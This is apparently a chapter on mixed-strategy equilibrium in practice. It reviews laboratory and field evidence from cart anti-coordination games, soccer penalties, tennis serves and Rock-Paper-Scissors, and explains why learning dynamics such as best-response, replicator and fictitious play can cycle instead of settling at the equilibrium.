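In this part of the experiment, 138 people from Monash University's pool of volunteers played online. Each played eight paid blocks of 50 rounds, with the same partner throughout a block and a randomly chosen partner for the next. Rounds lasted four to eight seconds. In the low-information sessions, players saw neither the payoff table nor their partner's choices. In the high-information sessions, they saw their own payoffs and what their partner had done.

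All players also saw a bar next to each action as a guide to how good it was. In some sessions, the bars showed each action's average payoff so far. In others, they showed what the player would have earned by choosing a different action in the rounds when they had used their current one.

In equilibrium, two players who mix independently choose the same action a third of the time. In the last 30 rounds of each block, the players did so much less often:

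| Information | What the bars showed | Rounds in which the players matched |
|---|---|---|
| Low | What other actions would have earned | 15% |
| Low | What each action had earned | 21% |
| High | What other actions would have earned | 16% |
| High | What each action had earned | 22% |

The two players chose different actions from each other more often than they would in equilibrium. They therefore earned about 117 to 128 points a round on average, compared with 100 in equilibrium and 150 for partners who never match. This departure would not have been visible in the frequencies of the separate actions, which ranged from 27% to 41% and were mostly within a few points of the one-third expected in equilibrium.

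Friedman and colleagues compare this behaviour with a correlated equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for pairs of choices under which a player who knows only their own choice has no reason to change it. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two choices are independent. In the cart game, one correlated equilibrium gives each of the six ways of standing apart a probability of 1/6. If Ines is at B, Paul is equally likely to be at A or C. She then expects 1.5 from staying, 1 from moving to A and 0.5 from moving to C, so she stays.

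The players' choices became linked without any outside signal because both players were reacting to the same history. They tended to switch when the bars indicated that another action would have paid more, and otherwise to stay put, so a pair that had landed on different actions could remain on them for a while. But individual pairs matched correlated equilibrium less closely than the group did. Only 20% to 43% of pairs, depending on the treatment, had average earnings that some correlated equilibrium could produce, though this is still more than the 11% expected if pairs' earnings were spread evenly over all the earnings possible in the game.

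These results are evidence against independent mixing, but not necessarily against rational play. The one-third prediction is for a single round, and people who meet the same partner 50 times can do better by learning to choose different actions. Friedman and colleagues limited the information in some sessions partly to discourage deliberate long-run strategies, but players chose the same action about as rarely when they had more information.

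There is little evidence on whether people choose the equilibrium proportions in strict anti-coordination games. The equilibrium in this experiment is to choose each action a third of the time, so the observed shares can't distinguish equilibrium play from indifference or carelessness. An experiment based on the uneven example would be more informative, particularly if players had a new partner in every round. If they chose B about 47% of the time and A about 20%, equal mixing couldn't explain the result.

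### Penalty kicks

Laboratory subjects are mostly beginners at the games they play. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) argue in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* that students understand the rules of a simple game but lack the experience, time and incentive to learn to play it well. Professional athletes, by contrast, have spent their lives practising their sport, and a lot of money depends on the result.

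A penalty kick in soccer is a natural example of a three-action game. The kicker can aim left, centre or right, the goalkeeper can dive either way or stay put, and they must choose at almost the same moment. The game is more like Matching Pennies than the carts example, because the goalkeeper wants to match the kicker's choice and the kicker wants to avoid a match.

Nobody knows the exact scoring chances for each pair of choices, so researchers can't calculate the equilibrium mix and compare it with the players' choices. They test its consequences instead. In equilibrium, a kicker who uses several directions should score equally often with each. As in the cart game, the other player's mix makes the options equally good, so a kicker's scoring rates test the goalkeepers' mix rather than the kicker's own.

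The theory also predicts how often each player chooses the centre. Suppose a kick to one side scores 60% of the time if the goalkeeper dives that way and 95% of the time otherwise. A kick down the middle scores 90% of the time if the goalkeeper dives and never if the goalkeeper stays. In equilibrium, the goalkeeper then stays about 12% of the time, while the kicker aims for the centre more often, about 16% of the time. The kicker is indifferent among the three directions because each scores about 80% of the time.

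Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) tested a model of this kind on all 459 penalties taken over three years in the top French and Italian leagues. According to a review by Gauriot and colleagues, kickers chose the centre more often than goalkeepers, as the model predicts. The study also tested whether each of the 27 kickers who had taken at least five penalties scored equally often in every direction. The test rejected equal scoring for five of them at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce an average of 2.7 rejections. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because five or more rejections would occur about one time in eight even if all 27 kickers satisfied it.

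Finding no significant difference between a kicker's scoring rates on the two sides is not strong evidence for the theory if he has taken only a handful of kicks. With so few kicks, the test has low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a departure that really exists. Suppose a player takes 30 penalties, half to each side, and scores 90% of the time on one side and 70% on the other. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this large difference only about 28% of the time.

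Palacios-Huerta (2003) used a larger sample of 1,417 penalties and focused on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 penalties each. The test rejected equal scoring rates at the 5% level for only two kickers, when about one would be expected by chance. But as the calculation for 30 kicks shows, the test could have missed many real differences. The study also combined kicks to the centre with kicks to the player's natural side, which reduced the game to two actions.

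Combining data from different opponents can create the reverse problem. Suppose a kicker scores 90% of the time in either direction against a weak goalkeeper and 60% in either direction against a strong one. If eight of ten kicks against the weak goalkeeper go left and eight of ten against the strong one go right, the combined scoring rates are 84% on the left and 66% on the right. The kicker seems to choose left too rarely, although both sides give the same chance of scoring against each goalkeeper. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* describes a field experiment designed to avoid this problem by having the same kickers and goalkeepers face each other repeatedly. Most players' behaviour was consistent with the theory, and some of the apparent violations arose only when the analysis treated different opponents as identical.

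If professionals have learned a general skill of mixing, they should also be good at unfamiliar games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) reported that professional soccer players followed the equilibrium in abstract laboratory games. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) could not reproduce the result, and Wooders (2010) argued that the 2008 data did not fit equilibrium, so it is doubtful that the skill carries over. A goalkeeper may know from long practice when to stay in the middle and still be no better than other people at Rock-Paper-Scissors.

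### Tennis serves

Tennis offers far more data, because one player serves to the same opponent dozens of times in a match. Gauriot and colleagues analysed 465,262 serves from professional matches between 2005 and 2009, using Hawk-Eye ball-tracking data. They classified each serve as left or right. If the receiver plays the equilibrium mix, the server should win equally often on serves to either side.

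For men, the fit was very close. On second serves from the right-hand side of the court, men served left 30% of the time and won 52.5% of those points, compared with 52.0% when they served right. As equilibrium requires, the win rates were almost equal even though the frequencies were very different. Averages across all players could hide differences that cancel out, so Gauriot and colleagues also compared the win rates separately for each server, match, side of the court and type of serve. For men's first serves, they rejected equal win rates at the 5% level in 5.06% of 7,198 comparisons, very close to the 5% expected by chance.

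They then tested all the comparisons together. Their method includes a random draw to deal with small samples, so they repeated it 10,000 times. At the 5% level, the test rejected equilibrium in almost none of the runs for men's first serves, but in 45% of them for women's first serves and 16% for women's second serves. The women's data fit equal win rates well when the receiver was ranked in the upper half, but clearly did not when she was ranked in the lower half.

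Gauriot and colleagues also applied the same test to O'Neill's 1987 laboratory card game. The test rejected equilibrium in every run, even though the experiment had only 5,250 decisions. Together with the differences by ranking, this is the best evidence that expertise brings people closer to equilibrium. But the tennis evidence covers only two directions of serve, while players and coaches distinguish three: wide, down the middle of the court, and at the receiver's body.

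Gauriot and colleagues argue that the simplification is harmless because, in equilibrium, every kind of serve in use should win equally often, however the serves are grouped. That is correct if the theory holds, but otherwise grouping can hide departures from equilibrium, since a weak body serve may be averaged with a strong serve to the same side. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, kept the three directions separate and rejected the hypothesis that all serving strategies give the same chance of winning the service game. They also calculated each player's best serving strategy and found that most elite servers could significantly raise their chance of winning by adopting it.

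*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) also uses three directions, and separates ordinary points from "pressure" points such as deuce and break points, where the server is in more danger of losing the game. It tests whether ten of the best male servers of 2010–2015 win equally often with each direction and use each one equally often on both kinds of point. The test rejected this hypothesis at the 1% level for the ten players together, and at the 5% level for six of them individually. When the researchers ignored pressure, the test rejected it for only two individual players at the 5% level and for none at the 1% level.

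An average can conceal a predictable pattern, as it did in the 1980 Wimbledon final between Björn Borg and John McEnroe. When serving from the left side of the court, McEnroe went down the middle almost exactly half the time, which looks unpredictable. But at 30–40, when he would have lost the game by losing the point, he did so only 20% of the time. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving over before the serve, correctly expecting it to go wide.

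The researchers combined matches against different opponents to collect enough pressure points, and this pooling may have caused false rejections of the kind described for penalty kicks. They reduced the risk by using only hard-court matches against right-handed players of similar rank with two-handed backhands. Pooling also probably doesn't explain all the rejections, because the same pooled matches gave few rejections until the researchers separated the points by pressure.

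The rejections are harder to interpret. On ordinary points from the left side, John Isner won 72% of the time when he served wide and 65% when he served down the middle, but he served wide only 38% of the time and down the middle 56%. On pressure points he served wide more often. If his serve on one point had no effect on later points, he would have been underusing his best serve. But a receiver may get used to a serve he sees too often, so Isner could have been right to save it for the points that mattered most.

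## Can a player's next choice be predicted from earlier rounds?

When people play repeatedly, equilibrium requires them to choose each action in the right proportion and to keep their choices unpredictable. This is because an opponent who can guess a player's next choice has a better reply than the equilibrium mix.

If Ines rotates strictly (A, B, C, A, B, C and so on), she goes to each place a third of the time, as equilibrium requires in the even example. But she is always at B the morning after A, and never on any other morning. In equilibrium, the probability of finding her at B would be one third whatever had happened before. A link between a choice and earlier rounds is called serial dependence.

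The relevant history includes the opponent's choices and the results. If Ines repeats her choice after a good morning and changes it after a bad one, her choices may look irregular to someone who sees only the list of her pitches. Paul knows how each morning went, so he can still predict her next choice.

As Zhou (2016) explains in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, an opponent might detect and exploit any regularity, so the safe course is to make each choice independently of all earlier ones. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who rotated like Ines could lose every round. Rotation does Ines much less harm in the cart game. Once Paul spots the pattern, he sets up one step ahead of her and earns 2 every morning, but she still earns 1, her equilibrium payoff. In the uneven example she would earn 1 instead of 17/15. The pattern isn't an equilibrium in either game, because Ines could earn more by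 surprising him. Reacting to the past can even help both sellers, as it did in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, where partners learned to keep apart.

Early laboratory work showed that people can come close to the equilibrium proportions and still be predictable. In O'Neill's 1987 card game, 25 pairs of players each chose one of four cards 105 times. The equilibrium was to play the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20%. Players came close to these proportions overall, which O'Neill took as support for the theory. Brown and Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and found that many players' choices depended on what had happened in earlier rounds.

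### Six players, 300 rounds

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) looked for such dependence in a much larger experiment, reported in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*. They divided 360 students at Zhejiang University into 60 groups of six, and each group played 300 rounds. In every round, a computer paired the six players at random, then showed them their own payoff and both players' actions. A loss paid nothing, a tie paid 1 point, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 points, depending on the version. Twelve groups played each version. The researchers adjusted the exchange rate so that equilibrium play would earn about 50 yuan in every version.

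In one of the groups playing for 1.1 points, all six players settled on Rock after 72 rounds and stayed there, earning 1 point a round each instead of the 0.7 they could expect in equilibrium. Any of them could have earned 1.1 by switching to Paper. Wang and colleagues left this group out of their analysis.

The remaining 354 players chose Rock 36% of the time, Paper 33% and Scissors 32% (rounded). These shares are close to equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues consider them consistent with it. But Rock was slightly ahead in all five versions, so its lead is probably not chance. The researchers suggest that players chose Rock more often because it was the leftmost option on the screen. Individuals' shares also varied two to three times as much as they would if everyone had chosen at random with equal probabilities. Their shares of Rock ranged from 11% to 68%.

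The order of the choices was further from equilibrium. A shift up is a change to the action that beats the one just played, such as Rock to Paper. A shift down is a change to the action that loses to it, such as Rock to Scissors. Wang and colleagues call these counter-clockwise and clockwise shifts. Overall, players were more likely to repeat their last action than to shift in either direction, especially when a win paid only 1.1.

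After winning, players were considerably more likely to repeat their action than to shift up or down. After losing, they were most likely to shift down, except in the version with wins of 1.1. For someone who has just lost with Rock, shifting down means playing Scissors, which beats the winner's Paper if the winner repeats it. But in this experiment the next opponent was someone else four times out of five, so players had little chance to gain from shifting down and ran little risk by being predictable themselves.

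These individual habits made the whole group's choices cycle. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the six players chose each action in each round, and plotted the counts as a point in a triangle whose centre represents two players on each action. They then added up the angles by which the point turned around the centre from round to round. If everyone chose independently of the past, turns in the two directions would cancel out over time. Instead, 48 of the 59 groups had a net rotation from slightly too much Rock to slightly too much Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again. On average, groups completed one full turn every 32 to 56 rounds, depending on the version.

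| Points for a win | Measured turns per round | Predicted from responses to winning, tying and losing | Predicted from each player's own last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.026 | −0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.030 | −0.0024 |
| 9 | 0.022 | 0.018 | −0.0075 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.017 | −0.0081 |

The third column comes from a model of conditional responses, in which a player's probabilities of repeating an action, shifting up or shifting down depend on whether the player won, tied or lost the last round. Wang and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the players' choices and calculated how a group of such players would behave. The last column comes from a model in which players look only at their own last action. It predicts almost no turning, so the cycles must come from players reacting to each other.

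The cycle can arise if winners tend to repeat their choice and losers tend to change theirs. Suppose four players choose Rock, one chooses Paper and one chooses Scissors. The Paper and Scissors players each meet Rock with probability 4/5, and when they do, Paper wins and Scissors loses. The Paper player will therefore probably stay and the Scissors player will probably switch, so the group drifts from an excess of Rock towards an excess of Paper. Even when Wang and colleagues made shifts up and down equally likely in the model, the groups turned upwards, at 0.015 to 0.024 turns per round.

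The close fit is weaker evidence than a fit to new data would be, because the response probabilities and the measured cycles come from the same 300 rounds. But it does show that a very short memory can produce the cycles. The model also predicts that each player will use every action a third of the time, as in equilibrium, so the overall shares can't distinguish the two.

### Can conditional responses pay better than equilibrium?

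Wang and colleagues also calculated how much a group could earn if all its members used the best possible conditional responses. The average payoff depends only on the number of ties. Each player gets 1 for a tie, *a* for a win and 0 for a loss, so the two players average *a*/2 when they don't tie. If a fraction *τ* of games are ties, the average payoff is *τ* + (1 − *τ*)*a*/2. In equilibrium *τ* is 1/3, which gives (1 + *a*)/3. If *a* is greater than 2, players earn more on average when there are fewer ties.

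The researchers tried 2.4 billion randomly chosen sets of response probabilities for a group of six. The best set reduced ties from 33% of games to about 26%, which raised the average payoff by 0.035(*a* − 2), where *a* is the payoff for a win. When a win pays 100, equilibrium play earns about 33.7 a round and the best set earns about 3.4 more, a gain of 10%. When a win pays 4, the gain is 4%.

Players who follow this rule almost always repeat their action after a win or a loss, and change it about 18% of the time after a tie. Ties are most common when many players choose the same action, so the rule gradually spreads players across the three actions. With two players on each action, a player meets someone using the same action only one time in five.

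In the calculation, players earn 10% more than in equilibrium only if all six follow the rule, and a rule drawn at random usually earned less than equilibrium play. The real groups gained almost nothing. With wins of 100, players averaged 0.05 points a round more than in equilibrium, with a standard error of 0.37. The surplus was more than two standard errors above zero only in the version with wins of 1.1, where ties are valuable. Wang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the small surpluses as a sign that players were adjusting their responses to earn more.

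### Why are people predictable?

The habits that Wang and colleagues found are not universal. In another experiment, 31 students each played 225 rounds, without money or points at stake, against a computer that used the three actions equally often in random order. After losing, they were more likely to change their action than to repeat it. They also tended to change after a tie, usually by shifting up. After a win they had no reliable tendency, although repeating was slightly more common than either shift. Players who had just shifted in one direction were also more likely to shift that way again.

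In their review of such experiments, *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (2021), Brockbank and Vul conclude that changing after a loss is a more consistent habit than repeating after a win. Individuals also differ, as Zhang and colleagues' players did, so a player can't rely on a rule such as "winners repeat" to beat a particular stranger.

One explanation for serial dependence is that people try to be random and fail. People asked to imitate a series of coin tosses alternate too often and produce too few long runs of heads or tails. Rapoport and Budescu suggested that people remember only their last few choices and try to make each short stretch look balanced. But this would lead players to repeat their last action too rarely, whereas the players in Wang and colleagues' groups repeated it too often. It also doesn't explain why players respond to what their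 opponent did.

Brockbank and Vul argue that people are often trying to outwit their opponents instead. Someone looking for a pattern has a reason to watch the results and the other player's choices, and so to react to them. Most experiments can't test this idea properly, because players face a computer that chooses at random or a new partner each round, and so have no stable pattern to find. They may still look for one, so habits in those experiments fit either explanation.

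Brockbank and Vul (2020), in *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, had 58 pairs of students each play 300 rounds together. The leading player in each pair finished 19 wins ahead on average, compared with the 11 expected if both had chosen at random. Some players were therefore exploiting their partner's habits, but only slightly. They did not win in streaks, which suggests that they were using stable tendencies in their partner's play rather than briefly guessing the partner's plan.

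Brockbank and Vul then calculated how many wins an opponent could have gained by perfectly exploiting various patterns in each player's choices. The most valuable pattern was how players' shifts depended on the previous round's result and their own previous shift. It would have given the opponent a lead of roughly 90 wins.

That figure exaggerates how predictable people are, because even random choices contain accidental patterns. The previous result and the previous shift combine in nine ways, each occurring only about 33 times in 300 rounds. The same calculation would give an apparent lead of about 44 wins against someone who chose completely at random. Even after allowing for this, opponents could have exploited the players' choices much more than they did.

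Weak habits are hard to spot and give an opponent little advantage. Suppose that after a win, a player repeats the same action 40% of the time, shifts up 30% of the time and shifts down 30% of the time. An opponent who knows this can play the action that beats a repeat, winning 40% of those rounds and losing 30%. Only about a third of all rounds follow a win by the player, so the opponent gains a lead of about three wins per 100 rounds.

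### Which patterns do people notice?

Researchers can program an opponent to play with a strong pattern of a known kind. *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) describes two experiments with such opponents. Brockbank and Vul later published the experiments as *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024).

In one experiment, 217 students each played 300 rounds against one of seven programs. Nobody told them what sort of opponent they had. Each program followed a fixed rule 90% of the time and chose each of the other two actions 5% of the time. A player who knew the rule could win 90% of rounds, compared with a third by guessing.

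| What the program's choice depended on | Number of programs | Players' average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One previous action, either its own or the player's | 4 | 59% to 67% |
| Whether it had won, tied or lost | 2 | 40% and 41% |
| The previous result and its own previous shift | 1 | 34% |

Players quickly learned to beat the four simplest programs, which followed rules such as shifting up every time or copying the player's last action. They did better than chance against the two programs that reacted to the result only in the last 100 rounds. Even then, they won reliably only after ties, having learned only that part of the rule. They never did better than chance against the most complicated program.

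Of the two programs that reacted to results, one repeated its choice after a win and shifted up after a loss. Brockbank's players did not reliably exploit its habit of repeating after a win, even though Wang and colleagues found the same habit in their own players. People can apparently have a habit without recognising it in someone else. The weak results of Zhang and colleagues' players against programs with similar rules also suggest this.

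### Can people escape an opponent who exploits them?

The other experiment reversed the roles. Each of 192 students played 300 rounds against one of eight programs that looked for a pattern in the student's choices. The simplest programs counted how often the student had repeated a choice, shifted up or shifted down. If shifts up were most common and the student had just played Rock, the program predicted Paper and played Scissors. Other programs kept separate counts for different histories, such as each possible result of the previous round.

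| Counts the program kept | Number of programs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Students beat both |
| 9 | 3 | Students beat one and were about level with two |
| 27 | 3 | All three beat the students |

The programs with 27 counts beat most students. One used the student's last two actions and beat 16 of 20 students. Another used the previous result and the previous shift, and beat 22 of 26. These results can't come from accidental patterns, as the earlier calculation of possible leads could, because a program has to predict each choice before seeing it. A student who rolled a die would have broken even on average against every program.

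If students had rolled a die, they would also have given up the wins they gained against the simplest programs. A program that always plays the best reply to the most common pattern is predictable, so students could anticipate its choices and beat it. They apparently did this by becoming more regular in ways that the program wasn't tracking. For example, one program tracked how students' choices depended on its last action, but not how they depended on the students' own last action. Students facing it developed stronger habits based on their own last action, such as shifting up from it.

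Brockbank tested this tactic with simulated players who always made the same shift. About 36% of them gained a lead of 0.2 wins a round, most of the others won about as often as they lost, and roughly 10% lost every round. The tactic works only for someone who drops it when it fails, so the students' success suggests they were tracking how well it worked. The simulations showed no similar advantage against the other simple program, and it is less clear how students beat it.

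Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, compared the programs' success with the patterns in the earlier games between students. The correlation across the eight patterns was 0.96, so the patterns that were strongest against a human partner were also the hardest to escape. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimated strength of a pattern rises with the number of counts even when choices are random, and the programs with more counts also did better.

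People may miss complicated patterns because they can't remember enough, can't work out the right reply in time, or never think of the right rule. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, using an agent built on a large language model. The agent proposes rules the opponent might be following and tests them as the game goes on. It played the seven fixed programs from Brockbank's experiment, and succeeded and failed against them much as people had. When the researchers described the programs' strategies to it in words, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven.

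Cross and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is thinking of the right hypothesis. Their evidence supports this well for the agent but only indirectly for people, who may get similar scores for different reasons. A person who knew the rule might still find it hard to apply within the ten seconds allowed for each choice. Telling human players the rule would test the conclusion more directly. Brockbank and Vul proposed a similar test in 2021, with the opponent's strategy displayed throughout the game.

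### Do human opponents make people more random?

People randomise better in some conditions than in others. Brockbank and Vul cite an experiment by Neuringer (1986) in which people who repeatedly received feedback on statistical features of their sequences eventually produced sequences indistinguishable from a computer's on those measures. Rapoport and Budescu found that people chose more randomly when playing Matching Pennies than when asked to produce a random sequence. Having an opponent gives people a reason to avoid patterns, and might also disrupt the patterns they have.

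Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, looked for this effect in Rock-Paper-Scissors. They had only nine participants, but each played every other three times in matches of 300 rounds, which produced 216 sequences of choices. They measured each sequence's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is the number of new phrases found when reading the sequence from start to finish. Repeated patterns lower this number.

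When people played against a computer that chose at random, the highest complexity was 84. Against human opponents, only 6 of the 216 sequences exceeded this, and the highest reached 86, so human opponents did not make people's choices more complex in general. The few slightly higher scores are weak evidence of any effect, because the highest score in a set depends on how many sequences it contains. The 216 sequences also came from only nine people, so they are limited evidence of how people in general would play.

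Kim and colleagues also tested a possible mechanism. If one player overuses Rock, the other can respond with Paper, which should push the first to use Rock less. After a player chose the action that beats the opponent's most frequent recent action, the opponent's next few choices tended to be more evenly spread. To check whether this came from players reacting to each other, the researchers shifted one player's sequence so the rounds no longer lined up. Over all rounds, this tendency was about as strong in the shifted data as in the real data. It was clearly stronger in the real data only when the opponent's recent choices had been heavily unbalanced.

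The measure captures only how evenly a player uses the three actions, so someone who plays Rock, Paper, Scissors in strict rotation gets nearly the highest possible score despite being completely predictable. Players also put little pressure on each other to change. They chose the action that beats their opponent's recent favourite about 34% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

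## Why can play go round in cycles instead of settling at the equilibrium?

Habits such as repeating a winning choice made groups of six students drift slowly from Rock to Paper to Scissors. Players who look for better choices can also produce cycles. When many of them switch to the best response, a different response becomes best, so their next switch moves them another step around the cycle.

Suppose a large population plays Rock-Paper-Scissors in random pairs, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss. Each player occasionally reviews their choice and moves to the action with the highest expected payoff at that moment. At the start, 4/7 of the players use Rock, 1/7 use Paper and 2/7 use Scissors. Rock and Paper each earn 0 on average, and Scissors earns −1. When the first few players move to Paper, Rock's payoff falls and Paper becomes the only best response, so everyone who reviews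 after them moves to Paper too.

By the time half the players have reviewed, 4/7 of the population uses Paper. Scissors has now caught up with Paper, and the next reviewers move to Scissors:

| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Reviewers now move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | Paper |
| 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 | Scissors |
| 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | Rock |
| 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | Paper |

After three such phases the population is back where it started. It never reaches the equilibrium of one third each, although every player who switched chose a best response.

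### Two models of adjustment

This example follows the best-response dynamics, in which a small fraction of the population reviews at each moment and moves to the current best response. If **x** is the list of the three shares and b(**x**) is the best response to them, then

d**x**/d*t* = b(**x**) − **x**.

When Paper is the best response, b(**x**) is (0, 1, 0). Paper's share grows, and the other two shrink in proportion to their size.

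Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, compare this model with the replicator dynamics, which comes from biology. There, an action's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less:

dxᵢ/d*t* = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

where πᵢ is the expected payoff of action *i* and π̄ is the average payoff in the population. Among people, this can describe imitation. Players copy others who are doing well, so an action can spread without being the best response, but an action that nobody uses never appears.

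### When is the equilibrium stable?

Let a win pay *a*, a tie 0 and a loss −*b*. If a fraction *τ* of pairs tie, the average payoff in the population is (1 − *τ*)(*a* − *b*)/2, because the two players in every other pair earn *a* − *b* between them. Someone who mixes equally wins, ties and loses a third of the time each against any population, and so earns (*a* − *b*)/3. The equal mixer's advantage over the average is therefore

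(*a* − *b*)(*τ* − 1/3)/2.

The fraction of ties is x₁² + x₂² + x₃², which equals 1/3 when the shares are equal and is larger otherwise. When the shares are unequal, equal mixing earns more than the average if *a* is greater than *b*, and less if *a* is smaller.

Under the replicator dynamics, the growth rate of the product x₁x₂x₃ is the sum of the three shares' growth rates, which equals three times the equal mixer's advantage. The product is largest when the shares are equal. If *a* > *b*, the product rises until the shares are equal, so the population spirals in to the equilibrium. If *a* < *b*, the product falls, and the population spirals out until almost everyone uses the same action for long stretches. If *a* = *b*, as in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, the product stays constant and the population circles the equilibrium forever without spiralling in or out.

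Under the best-response dynamics, when *b* is positive, the highest available payoff always moves towards 0. While reviewers are moving to Paper, Paper earns 0 against each newcomer, so its payoff moves towards 0. When Scissors overtakes Paper, the highest payoff starts from the same value and keeps moving towards 0. In equilibrium the highest payoff is (*a* − *b*)/3, which is the lowest it can be, because the payoffs of the three actions always average (*a* − *b*)/3.

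If *a* > *b*, this minimum is positive, and the highest payoff falls to it as the population reaches the equilibrium. If *a* < *b*, the equilibrium payoff is negative, so a population near the equilibrium moves away from it. In the example with wins of 1 and losses of 2, the equilibrium payoff is −1/3, while the best response on the three-phase cycle always earns 0. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) uses this argument to prove that such games have a cycle that attracts almost every starting point. If *a* = *b*, the best-response dynamics converges, unlike the replicator dynamics.

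When the payoffs are unequal, the equilibrium payoff again determines whether the equilibrium is stable. Measured relative to matching, it is (a₁a₂a₃ − b₁b₂b₃) divided by the sum of the weights. In a game of the Rock-Paper-Scissors type, the equilibrium is stable if the product of the wins exceeds the product of the losses, and unstable if it is smaller. Comparing sums would give the wrong answer for wins of 1, 1 and 7 and losses of 2, 2 and 2. The wins have the larger sum, but their product is 7 against 8, so the equilibrium is unstable. In a zero-sum game the wins and losses are the same three numbers, so the products are equal and every such game is on the borderline between stable and unstable.

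Strict anti-coordination always passes the test, because all three b's are negative, which makes their product negative, while the product of the a's is positive. But a population of coffee sellers approaches the equilibrium differently from players of Rock-Paper-Scissors. Suppose the sellers in the uneven example start with a third at each pitch. B is the best response to equal shares, so sellers who review their choice move to B. When a quarter of the sellers have reviewed, the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and sellers at B and C both earn 1.25.

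In Rock-Paper-Scissors, reviewers would now all go to C. In this game, a newcomer to C lowers C's payoff more than B's, because a seller earns nothing against a rival at the same pitch. C's payoff therefore can't rise above B's, and one reviewer goes to B for every two who go to C, which keeps the two payoffs equal. After a further fifth of the sellers have reviewed, the shares at A, B and C are 1/5, 7/15 and 1/3, so the population has reached the equilibrium mix without completing a cycle.

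### Two fixed sellers

The population of sellers settles because sellers who move to the same pitch make it worse for each other. This effect is missing when Ines and Paul are the only players. If Ines moves to B, she makes B worse for Paul but not for herself.

Suppose they play the even example and take turns to move to the best response to the other's current pitch:

| Who has just moved | Ines | Paul | Ines earns | Paul earns |
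|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | B | A | 2 | 1 |
| Paul | B | C | 1 | 2 |
| Ines | A | C | 2 | 1 |
| Paul | A | B | 1 | 2 |
| Ines | C | B | 2 | 1 |
| Paul | C | A | 1 | 2 |

Ines then moves to B, and they are back at the start, having gone through all six combinations in which their choices differ without ever matching. So these two do not settle at the equilibrium, although a population of sellers does. Each earns 1.5 on average, compared with 1 in equilibrium.

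The result depends on where the sellers start and when each one moves. If both start at A and each responds every morning to the other's last pitch, they go to B together, then to C together, and never earn anything. Friedman and colleagues' players stood apart more often than they would have by mixing independently, but not every time.

A longer memory doesn't lead the sellers to the equilibrium. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to the other's whole record, as if the other player were drawing actions at random from it. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), notes that this method was already known to converge in two-player games that are zero-sum or give each player two actions, then gives an example with three actions in which it does not converge. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, Shapley's example is the even example with one player's actions renamed.

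Suppose Ines starts at B and Paul at A, and each stays put when two pitches look equally good. They go through the six pairs in the same order as before, but they stay longer at each one:

| Ines and Paul | Mornings in a row |
|---|---|
| B and A | 1 |
| B and C | 3 |
| A and C | 9 |
| A and B | 24 |
| C and B | 63 |

The runs lengthen because it takes more new evidence each time to outweigh the old record. Shapley's proof implies that in this game each run is at least twice as long as the one before, so the overall shares of time never settle. After these 100 mornings, Ines has spent 63% of her time at C. The next run lasts 162 mornings and raises that share to 86%. It then falls while she spends even longer at B.

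Shapley's argument applies to a class of games with the same order of payoffs, however the players break ties. But it assumes that Ines treats even Paul's 87 mornings in a row at B as chance draws from his record. Real sellers would probably notice such a run and give more weight to recent mornings.

### The Shapley polygon and its time average

Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007) note that in continuous time, fictitious play follows the same paths as the best-response dynamics but slows down as the record of past play grows. When the path does not lead to the equilibrium, it may approach a closed loop with straight sides, which Benaïm and colleagues call a Shapley polygon. In the game with wins of 1 and losses of 2, the polygon is a triangle whose corners are the three states in the table at the start of this section. Shapley worked out a six-sided loop for two separate players in a related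 game.

Under classical fictitious play, the players' overall shares keep moving round the polygon, more and more slowly. Benaïm and colleagues show that if players put more weight on recent rounds, their beliefs go round at a steady speed instead, so each cycle takes about as long as the last and the average over many cycles converges. If players forget slowly and make few mistakes, the average converges to the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP. Each action's share in the TASP is the fraction of the time it is the best response.

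In the example with wins of 1 and losses of 2, the three phases last equally long, so the TASP is one third for each action, the same as the equilibrium mix. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell cycling from equilibrium play. The TASP can also be close to the equilibrium mix in uneven games. In one of Benaïm and colleagues' examples, every win is worth 1 and the losses are 3, 3 and 2. The equilibrium mix is about (0.28, 0.31, 0.41), and the TASP is about (0.29, 0.34, 0.37).

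Some researchers suggest that cycles explain a puzzle in experiments on price competition. The distribution of prices over a whole session was close to the mixed equilibrium, even though that equilibrium is unstable under most models of learning. When researchers re-examined one of the experiments, they found clear price cycles.

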